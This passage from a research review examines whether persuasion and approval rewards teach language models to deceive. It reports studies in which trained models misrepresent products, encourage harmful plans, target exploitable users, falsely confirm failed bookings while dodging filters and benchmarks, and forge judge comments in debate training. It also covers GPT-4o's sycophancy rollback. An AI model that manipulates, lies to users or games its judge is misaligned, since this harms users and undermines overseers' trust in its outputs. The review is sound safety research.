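Training usually made the speakers more persuasive to the simulated audience. When the audience compared texts from the trained and untrained Llama speakers, it chose the trained speaker's text about 56% of the time in sales, 54% to 55% in elections and 52% to 53% on social media. The trained Qwen speaker did almost no better than the untrained one in sales, but won about 52% to 53% of comparisons in elections and 55% to 58% on social media. The audience was choosing between two texts about the same source, so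 a result of 56% doesn't mean that a company would sell 6% more.

To look for harmful side effects, El and Zou had GPT-4o check every test message. The table shows the percentage that it flagged.

| What the checker looked for | Speaker | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
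| New figures in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| New figures in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

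Rates rose in nine of the ten rows. The examples are easy to recognise as falsehoods. One trained speaker described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't list the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the article was at least 78.

The best-known figures from the experiment are relative increases, which look much larger than the underlying rates. The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The rise was from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more flagged pitches per thousand. The two figures also come from different versions of the Llama speaker. The version that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, while the version with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points. The election figures combine a Llama speaker's gain with a Qwen speaker's harms, but the social media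 figures come from a single speaker.

Some of the changes may be due to chance. The Qwen speaker's rate of misrepresentation rose by 57% after rejection fine-tuning, but only from about 9 flagged pitches to about 15 out of 1,024. El and Zou averaged three runs of the checker, which reduces inconsistency in its answers but doesn't show how much the results would vary with other products or a second round of training. The rise in new figures in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to explain by chance.

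Misrepresentation and invention also don't track gains in appeal very closely. Qwen's misrepresentation rose after rejection fine-tuning even though its sales pitches became no more popular. Llama's posts became more popular while the number with new figures fell by up to 29%.

The results depend heavily on what the checker counts. It counts a text as disinformation if it contains any figure that doesn't appear explicitly in the prompt. This catches the false death toll, but it would also flag a true figure that the model remembered, and it would miss an invented quotation with no number in it. The populism test checks for phrases such as "the system is broken", which may be objectionable without being false. Neither test measures whether readers end up with less accurate beliefs.

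El and Zou compared the checker's answers with human labels on 100 examples, 20 for each question, and found that they agreed on 88. For misrepresentation, the checker flagged none of the ten harmless pitches. But a checker that wrongly flagged one harmless pitch in a hundred would also usually flag none out of ten, and those errors alone would produce a rate about equal to Qwen's original 0.91%.

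El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated listeners who had randomly assigned ages, sexes, incomes, levels of education and places of residence instead of biographies. The speakers gained at least as much on average as before, but several of the harms disappeared.

| What the checker looked for | Average relative change, audience with biographies | Average relative change, audience with demographic profiles |
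|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| New figures in campaign statements | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Populist language | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| New figures in social media posts | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts | +22.1% | −5.7% |

Even the remaining 9.2% rise in new figures on social media comes from one of the four trained speakers, whose rate rose by 77%. The other three used fewer new figures than before. The most consistent effect is a rise in populist language, which occurred for both speakers with both audiences and both training methods. What speakers learn from a persuasion reward seems to depend heavily on the listener, even when the listeners are the same model with different descriptions.

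El and Zou also tested one speaker, a Llama model trained with text feedback, on people. Participants preferred its product description to another in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), so its appeal extended beyond the simulated shoppers. The test doesn't show whether inaccurate statements contributed to that appeal, because El and Zou didn't compare the results for accurate and inaccurate descriptions. Real customers may know more than the simulated ones. El and Zou suggest that training on human feedback could reduce fabrication if people penalise claims they know to be false.

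### Choosing the replies that persuade people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) measured both persuasion and accuracy in conversations with people. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part across three experiments, and most of them discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

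To make the models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much people's opinions would change. At each turn, the speaker wrote at least 12 possible replies, and this reward model picked the one with the largest predicted change. Because the speaker's parameters stayed the same, the method shows which replies score highest under a persuasion reward, but not what a speaker might learn through long training.

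The table shows the effects of this method and three other comparisons. Opinion changes are in points on the 100-point scale, and accuracy is the percentage of checkable claims that a fact-checking model rated above 50 out of 100.

| Comparison | Change in persuasive effect | Change in accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models with the reward model, compared with the same models without it | +2.32 | −2.22 |
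| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations, compared with models without this training | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025, compared with GPT-4o from August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama-405B with instructions to use fabricated information, compared with instructions to use facts | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

With the reward model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model moved opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, which made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The reward model improved commercial models less, by an average of 0.63 points over two experiments, perhaps because their alternative replies were too similar to offer much choice.

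Unlike in El and Zou's experiments, training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive. This may be because stronger models wrote many of those conversations, and the Llama models copied their more accurate claims. Imitating successful messages can spread good evidence as well as bad, depending on who wrote them.

The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o shows the largest loss of accuracy, but it is the weakest evidence about persuasion rewards. OpenAI changed the model's training between the versions without disclosing how, and any of those changes could have affected accuracy.

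Another result suggests why accuracy often falls as persuasion rises. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models different instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or present plenty of facts. The instruction to present facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be persuasive. It also led the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

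Persuasive models gave people more true claims as well as more false ones. An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which about 16% were inaccurate. Conversations contained an average of 22.1 claims, about 30% of them inaccurate, under the combinations of model, instructions and training that the researchers expected to persuade most. Multiplying these averages suggests that those combinations produced roughly three times as many accurate claims per conversation as the overall average (15.5 versus 4.7) and about seven times as many inaccurate ones (6.6 versus 0.9).

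Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the inaccurate claims themselves were persuasive. Instructing one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Across all their conditions, after controlling for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that more inaccurate claims led to more persuasion. They therefore lean towards the explanation that the falsehoods are a by-product of producing many specific claims, since a model may run out of accurate ones.

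The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The instructions to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment hardly tested what a model could achieve with far more lies. The wider comparison also counts all inaccuracies equally, although a wrong date and an invented study may have very different effects. Even if falsehoods are only a by-product, a persuasion reward gives a speaker no reason to avoid them when they persuade as well as accurate claims.

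The accuracy figures depend on a version of GPT-4o with web search, which checked more than 466,000 claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers. That is good agreement, but all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The checker may be less reliable for models that make more obscure claims, since it could give a low score to a true statement that is hard to find online.

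### What would settle the question

The experiments leave different gaps when compared by the three ways in which a persuasion reward can rise.

| Experiment | Better true arguments | Selective use of true facts | Falsehood or pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | More concrete plans, but no check of their accuracy | No measure | No measure |
| *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* | More detail, but no check of its accuracy | Varied messages, but no record of withheld facts | No measure |
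| El and Zou | Some gains in appeal without more new figures | No measure | More flagged messages in most comparisons, often from low rates |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | More accurate claims in the most persuasive conversations | No measure | A smaller share of accurate claims |

None of the four measured selective truth-telling, which a fact check alone would miss.

In all the experiments, specific messages persuaded listeners, whether they contained concrete plans, detailed explanations or large numbers of facts. This supports the hope that speakers will learn to give better arguments, but only if they have enough true and relevant details to offer. When they don't, the same reward encourages them to invent plausible ones. The amount of good evidence available to the speaker may therefore matter as much as the strength of the training, but none of the experiments varied that amount.

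A more decisive experiment would give the speaker a file of relevant facts and assign it a true conclusion half the time and a false one the other half. The experimenters would then measure how much training improved its persuasion in each case. If it moved listeners 10 points further towards both true and false conclusions, it would have learned techniques that work regardless of the facts. If the gains were 10 points for true conclusions and 2 points for false ones, it would have learned mainly to make good use of true evidence. Varying the size of the file would show whether a speaker invents more when it has fewer facts.

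The experimenters couldn't tell from those gains alone how the speaker achieved them, so they would also have to check its statements and omissions against the file and test what listeners had learned. They could separately ask listeners whether they felt pressured, provided that the answers didn't affect the reward. The final tests should include people, because a simulated listener may not notice the omissions or resent the pressure that a person would.

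The experimenters could test whether falsehoods cause persuasion by removing them from successful messages and showing the original and edited versions to new listeners. If both versions worked equally well, developers could correct the false claims without making the speaker less persuasive. If the edited versions were less persuasive, part of the speaker's reward would have come from the falsehoods, and further training would tend to bring them back.

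## Do speakers single out gullible users, and do their tricks carry over to people?

In 2024, Williams and colleagues showed with simulated users that a speaker trained on user approval can learn to mislead only the users who reward it for doing so, while treating everyone else well. Such tricks are less certain to work on people. Some would probably fail because simulated users react differently from real ones, but others depend on weaknesses that people share.

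### How the simulated users gave feedback

Williams and colleagues chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected approval to reward bad behaviour.

| Conversation | What raises the rating | What the speaker learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy, for problems such as gambling or overspending | Support for the user's harmful plan | Encourage the plan |
| Booking, with a tool that always fails | No mention of the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
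| Advice on whether to try something risky | The user takes the risk and enjoys it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's ideology | Agree, even with extreme views |

Another language model generated roughly 128,000 opening situations on 28 topics, so the speaker never saw the same one twice. In most tasks, a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played the users. It read a description of what the user wanted and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The experimenters averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. They used ratings instead of asking directly for a thumbs up or down because the models were bad at giving one only occasionally.

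The training algorithm was a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual replies labeled good or bad rather than from pairs of replies to the same message. In each round, the speaker held new conversations, usually 160 per environment. The experimenters took the best-rated sixteenth (10 of 160) as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They trained the speaker to make the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

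The speaker was also a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model, and its safety training made it behave well in nearly all the tasks at first. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds, which surprised Williams and colleagues. This result fits the argument that a speaker can reach an exploit through small steps. The same happened with three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

### Exploiting 2% of users

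In the therapy task, the experimenters then divided the users into two groups. Exploitable users rated the speaker highly for supporting their harmful plans, and the others rated it highly for talking them out of those plans. The speaker also saw notes, made to look like its memory of earlier conversations, that described exploitable users as dependent on the chatbot's advice and the others as independent.

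| Speaker | Average rating from exploitable users | Average rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with exploitable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% exploitable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

The speaker trained with 2% exploitable users learned to tell them apart from the others. In one test, the researchers gave it two versions of the same restaurant owner, who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The speaker encouraged him to explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as willing to do so, but told him to shout more when they described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible.

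Training favours telling users apart because it earns higher ratings. In a population with 2% exploitable users, the speaker that encouraged everyone would average about 1.6, compared with 6.7 for the original model and 7.1 for the speaker that told users apart. Ratings from exploitable users rose by 2.2 points, but because they are only 2% of the population, this adds just 0.044 to the average. A developer who watched only the average rating would not notice the exploitation.

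Williams and colleagues worried that describing users as gullible made them too easy to recognise, so they tried other cues in populations where half the users were exploitable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the rest. The speaker learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target the dependent users. It also learned to target exploitable users without any notes when the two groups' first messages differed clearly.

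The speaker made more mistakes when users' first messages differed only subtly, or when they were identical and it had to rely on the user's next reply. In those versions, it behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users.

The colour experiment shows that the speaker learned to use whatever sign predicted which users would reward harmful encouragement, rather than looking for gullibility as such. The "gullible" users consistently rewarded support for their plans and nothing else, so they were not gullible when they gave ratings.

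A cue has to be much more reliable when exploitable users are rare. Suppose the speaker can either encourage a user's harmful plan or behave as it did before training, and its rewards are the ratings in the table. Encouragement raises its reward by 4.31 points with an exploitable user and lowers it by 5.37 with anyone else, so the expected reward goes up only if the speaker is at least 55% sure that the user is exploitable. If half of all users are exploitable, the cue needs to be only 1.25 times as common among them as among other users, but if 2% are, it has to be about 61 times as common.

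The notes about dependence easily met this standard, because only exploitable users had them. The subtler cues might not have worked if 2% of users had been exploitable, but the researchers didn't test that combination.

### Why standard evaluations missed the harm

Williams and colleagues tested the trained speakers on three public benchmarks, where higher scores are worse. One measures whether a model changes its answers to quiz questions when the user suggests an answer. Another measures whether it praises a piece of work more when the user claims to like it or have written it. The third measures how often a model completes sentences with toxic text.

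| Speaker | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy task, exploitable users only | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy task, 2% exploitable users | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy task, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The speaker that exploited 2% of users scored slightly better than the original model on every benchmark. Its harmful behaviour depended on signs that the user was exploitable, and the benchmark questions contained no such signs.

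The behaviour spread to some situations outside the training data. The speaker trained only on risky advice also lied about failed bookings, and its average rating in the booking task was 7.68, compared with 2.91 for the original model. An evaluation that included similar situations could therefore have caught the behaviour, but its designers would have needed to know which situations to include.

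The researchers also had a speaker write private reasoning before each reply. In that reasoning, the speaker almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, even when it also planned to hide the drawbacks. In one example, after training on bookings, it wrote that mentioning the error would not be helpful. Asking the speaker to reason about its goals almost never led it to give better advice.

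### Safeguards that backfired

The researchers first tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into each round of training. The speaker learned to encourage harmful plans in the therapy task even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But its benchmark scores improved, as the last row of the table shows, so it looked safer even though the safeguard had helped little.

GPT-4o-mini then read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The filters tested included a yes-or-no judgement, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, the removed conversations were used as examples of bad behaviour. These filters often reduced harm, but none worked best across all the tasks.

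In the booking task, the filter stopped the speaker from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The speaker instead learned to discourage users from booking. One user wanted a festival pass but worried that subtitles might be tiring. The ticket search had failed, but the speaker didn't mention this. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The filter often missed this behaviour, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

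In the therapy and political tasks, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the speaker still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll (2024) compares the problem to whack-a-mole. When the filter removes one form of manipulation, another appears because the speaker is still rewarded for manipulating users.

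Developers could also withhold information about users from the speaker. A speaker usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Hiding the notes about users would make individuals harder to target, though their messages might still reveal who is gullible. It wouldn't help in the booking task, where no user can see the error.

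### Were the users built to be exploitable?

The researchers largely built the conditions for exploiting users into the simulations. When asked how the team identified exploitable users, Carroll said the researchers had set this up themselves through character traits. They also told the simulated booking customers to dislike errors, and made harmful actions in the advice task consistently lead to good experiences. The results therefore can't show how often a deployed chatbot would learn to exploit users.

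Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but argue that only a small minority of real users would need to give this kind of feedback. This is a good reply when a chatbot can recognise those users reliably, but weaker when they are hard to identify, because the chatbot would lose more from mistakes with the majority than it gained from the minority.

The objection applies less to the booking task. Real customers often cannot see what a chatbot's tools have done, and many would be pleased to hear that a booking had succeeded. The artificial part is how often the tool fails, which has more effect on how quickly a speaker would learn to lie than on whether the lie would please anyone.

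### Learning one simulator's habits

A speaker can also raise its reward by adapting to habits that only one simulated user has. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LOGIGEN* with an agent that handles customer-service requests. A simulated user explains what it wants and answers the agent's questions, and the agent changes records in a database. The reward depends on how closely the database matches the correct final version, not on the user's approval.

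DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user at two levels of temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. The user was almost deterministic at 0.1, and its wording varied much more at 1.0. The agent trained with the more predictable user learned faster and earned more reward. It also kept its high scores on a separate benchmark, as long as DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user there too.

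With GPT-4.1 as the user, the same agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied user earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first agent learned to phrase questions in ways that drew extra hints from the predictable user. The scores don't establish this, since the agent may instead have come to depend on one user's wording. The scores also don't show how well either agent would serve people, because GPT-4.1 was a simulated user too.

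Any customer who can't see the error might believe a false booking confirmation, whereas a trick that depends on how DeepSeek-V3.2 phrases its answers should fail with another model. More variety in the simulated users discourages these model-specific tricks, but it doesn't protect against a weakness that all the users share.

Training with varied listeners may make a speaker more persuasive. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* compared speakers trained with listeners that revised their beliefs in different ways with speakers trained only with listeners that followed Bayes' rule. The varied training increased the average change in belief by 2.5% to 12%, even when GPT-5-mini was the listener. In example conversations, speakers with this training seemed to anticipate counterarguments and use weak evidence more carefully, so the gain may reflect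 better arguments.

### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users behaved more alike, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when something went wrong. They also tended to rate the agent more favourably.

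A speaker trained with such simulated users may not learn that people resent pressure or that they challenge doubtful claims. The users' generous ratings matter mainly if they raise the scores of bad replies more than those of good ones, since raising every score equally would not change what the speaker learns.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so these tests could miss problems that affect those groups.

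A more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulated user. *OdysSim* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the weakest at behaving like real customers. The researchers link this to the models' helpful and agreeable style. An eight-billion-parameter model trained specifically to simulate human behaviour reacted to the agent almost as real users did.

Training a realistic simulator can go wrong in the same way as training a speaker. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a simulator rewarded by a discriminator, a model that tries to tell simulated conversations from real ones. When the researchers trained the discriminator only once, the simulator learned to exploit it, and its conversations became easier to recognise as fake. Retraining the discriminator repeatedly prevented this, although a gap between simulated and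 real conversations remained. The researchers could do this because they had real conversations to retrain it on.

Most of these comparisons concern customer service, where users have little reason to revise their beliefs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* addresses belief more directly by giving simulated listeners explicit rules for responding to evidence. One of them, a model by the economist David Grether, can be written for a yes-or-no question as

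odds after = (odds before)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. In Bayes' rule, α and β both equal 1. Suppose a listener gives a claim a probability of 0.4 and then hears evidence with a strength of 3. A Bayesian listener moves to 0.67, while one that overreacts with β = 2 moves to 0.86. Under another rule, a cautious listener moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer. Moving halfway would take it to 0.53.

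Language models followed such rules unevenly. In one test, they saw evidence from historical criminal trials over three rounds, starting with the strongest evidence for the prosecution. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases when told to follow Bayes' rule and in 26% when told to be cautious. GPT-OSS-120B convicted in 93.5% and 97.5% respectively, so telling it to be cautious did not reduce its convictions. Small models also had trouble following the rules. Reinforcement learning reduced their average error from about 0.26 to 0.19 on a probability scale, for settings outside the training range.

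Those errors measure distance from an equation, not from human beliefs. To compare the models with people, the researchers used 56,623 cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They fitted Grether's rule to the verdicts in each court session and told language models to follow the fitted rule. The stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% better this way than when told to play a character.

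Some of that improvement may come from fitting the rule to the court's own verdicts. The records also end in 1913, so matching them is weak evidence of how someone today would react to a persuasive chatbot.

There is some evidence that training with simulated people can carry over to real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites an agent that learned the cooperative cooking game Overcooked by playing with a model that imitated human players, and then coordinated well with people. But players in that game share a goal, so the agent had nothing to gain by deceiving its partner.

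The shopping chatbots trained by Liang and colleagues are a closer parallel because their false claims also misled people. However, those people could not challenge the chatbots in their own words.

A trick that works on several simulated users may still fail on people, because it could depend on something that language models have in common and people lack. *MIMESIS* (2026) tests trained agents, including persuasive ones, on nine simulated users, but warns that models from different families may share biases and that transfer to people remains untested.

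### When real users supplied the feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too eager to please. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

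The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so OpenAI thought the new reward had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

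OpenAI's tests missed the problem, much as the benchmarks had in the simulated experiments. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and decided to trust the positive results.

This case shows that approval from real people, as well as from simulated users, can reward behaviour that serves them badly. It is weaker evidence about how much harm the ratings caused, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

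The case also doesn't show that ChatGPT singled out vulnerable users. OpenAI reported that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. And because the ratings came from real users, the case can't show whether tricks learned from simulated users would work on people.

### Testing the tricks on people

A direct test would train speakers with simulated users and then have people talk to them freely. Williams and colleagues did not train with real users because repeated rounds would be expensive and, in tasks such as therapy, could be unethical. Testing a finished speaker on people is cheaper, and a booking task with small cash prizes would keep the risks low. Participants would agree in advance that they might be deceived and would learn the truth afterwards.

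The experimenters would train two speakers from the same model, one with a single simulated user and the other with a varied group. They would randomly assign participants to one of these speakers or to the original model. In some conversations, the booking tool would fail without the participant seeing it. Participants would rate the conversation, then estimate the probability that the booking had succeeded, earning a larger prize for a more accurate estimate. They would rate the conversation again after learning the outcome.

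Comparing the trained speakers with the original model would help to separate the possible explanations for a higher reward.

| What the speaker learned | Ratings from new simulated users | People's first ratings | People's beliefs about the booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits of one simulated user | No higher | No higher | Could go either way |
| A weakness common to language models | Higher | No higher | Could go either way |
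| A weakness that people share | Higher | Higher | Less accurate |
| Better ways to help | Higher | Higher | At least as accurate |

Studies need to measure people's beliefs separately from their ratings, because a lie can mislead someone without raising the speaker's rating. A participant might find the speaker pushy and still believe its false claim that the booking had succeeded.

Testing whether speakers target particular people would take more care. If 2% of people are exploitable, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 of them. The experimenters could first ask a much larger group to rate honest and flattering replies, then invite back equal numbers of those who preferred each kind. They would use speakers that had learned from notes about simulated users, and in a randomly chosen half of cases they would give the speaker notes about the participant's earlier conversation.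 If the speaker more often misled the people who preferred flattery, and the difference was larger when it had the notes, it would be using the notes to choose whom to deceive.

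## Does debate protect a weak AI judge during training?

When a simulated user receives a false booking confirmation, nobody is there to contradict it. Debate adds a critic, a speaker who is rewarded for contradicting such claims. In 2026, several research teams tested whether a critic can keep an AI judge reliable while speakers train against it. The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues had the most encouraging result, but it depended on a tight limit on how much the critic could write. In other experiments, the critics themselves learned to exploit the judge, or training barely changed the speakers.

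### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a speaker model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The speaker started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might surpass an older one that supervises its training.

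The same model played both the solver, which wrote the solution, and the critic, and the two roles split the reward according to the judge's votes. The experimenters compared this with training a solver on the judge's votes alone and with training one on the correct answers. The second comparison shows roughly how far the solver could improve.

To detect hacking, they measured how closely the judge's verdicts tracked the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

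correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions it rejects. A correlation of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts carry no information about which solutions are right.

Hacking may not show up in a judge's accuracy. Suppose that early in training 60 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 50 of these and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. Later, 75 are right, and the judge accepts all of them and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 80% both times, but the correlation between its verdicts and the right answers falls from 0.58 to 0.40 because the judge now accepts most wrong solutions.

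Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the correlation fell. The solver's accuracy on new problems improved at first, then declined. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Declined |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
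| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the best moment. Some of the delay in hacking may come from slower learning, since the experimenters used a learning rate four times lower for debate and only half of each batch trained the solver. However, both players seem to have largely stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy held up long after that.

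### What the solver and the critic learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to add fake comments from the judge or an opponent to its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

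When a critic was present, the solver no longer posed as the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally blamed the problem. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unsupported claims, which often convinced the judge. It also complained about ambiguous wording in the problem, which won a few votes but rarely a majority.

In most runs, the critic had instructions to put the truth first and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. A critic with openly adversarial instructions learned the same behaviour, because both earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

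Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from the critic because, after training, they would keep only the solver's first answer. A misleading critique then does no direct harm if the solver still learns to give correct answers. They compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue one side whatever the facts.

But the critic could also win without finding any mistakes, because the judge was biased towards longer texts. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew much longer, it won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, using instructions and a penalty for exceeding the limit. The critic could still reason privately at any length.

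All three limits prevented the collapse. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

Other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and didn't prevent the later decline.

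### Why judge errors are easy to learn

Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems to test how well the solver's learning carried over to new ones. A solver rewarded for correct answers improved faster on the training problems but did much worse on new ones. When the judge's votes were the reward, the gap in performance between training problems and new ones widened far less, so learning to convince the judge transferred more easily than learning to solve the problems.

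Their explanation is that a judge tends to make the same errors on all kinds of questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. A method for counting arrangements doesn't help with most geometry problems, but a judge that trusts a confident tone in counting problems will probably trust it in geometry problems too. If so, even a few training problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a speaker habits it then uses everywhere.

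This also helps explain why a critic might work. The habits that earn the solver the most reward recur across many problems, so the critic sees them often and can learn to respond to each. But the judge's bias toward long critiques also recurs, and the critic learned to exploit it.

Kenton and colleagues tried rewarding the critic for telling the truth instead, using problems with known answers and a solver that they no longer trained. The critic learned to judge solutions fairly well when they rewarded it for doing so correctly itself, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the frozen judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its initial opinion.

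### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with one that Wells and colleagues ran in 2026, which also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the judge's verdicts became much less reliable. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solver at first and attack only in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

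A solver can keep improving while its judge gets worse. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Then the critic becomes so harsh that the judge accepts only 40% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy drops from 82% to 50%, but the gap in expected reward between right and wrong solutions only shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3, so training still favours right solutions.

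If the solver had instead learned to get 90% of its wrong solutions accepted, right solutions would have had no advantage. An exploit by the critic may therefore do less damage than one by the solver, as long as the critic doesn't win every debate. If the critic wins every debate, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

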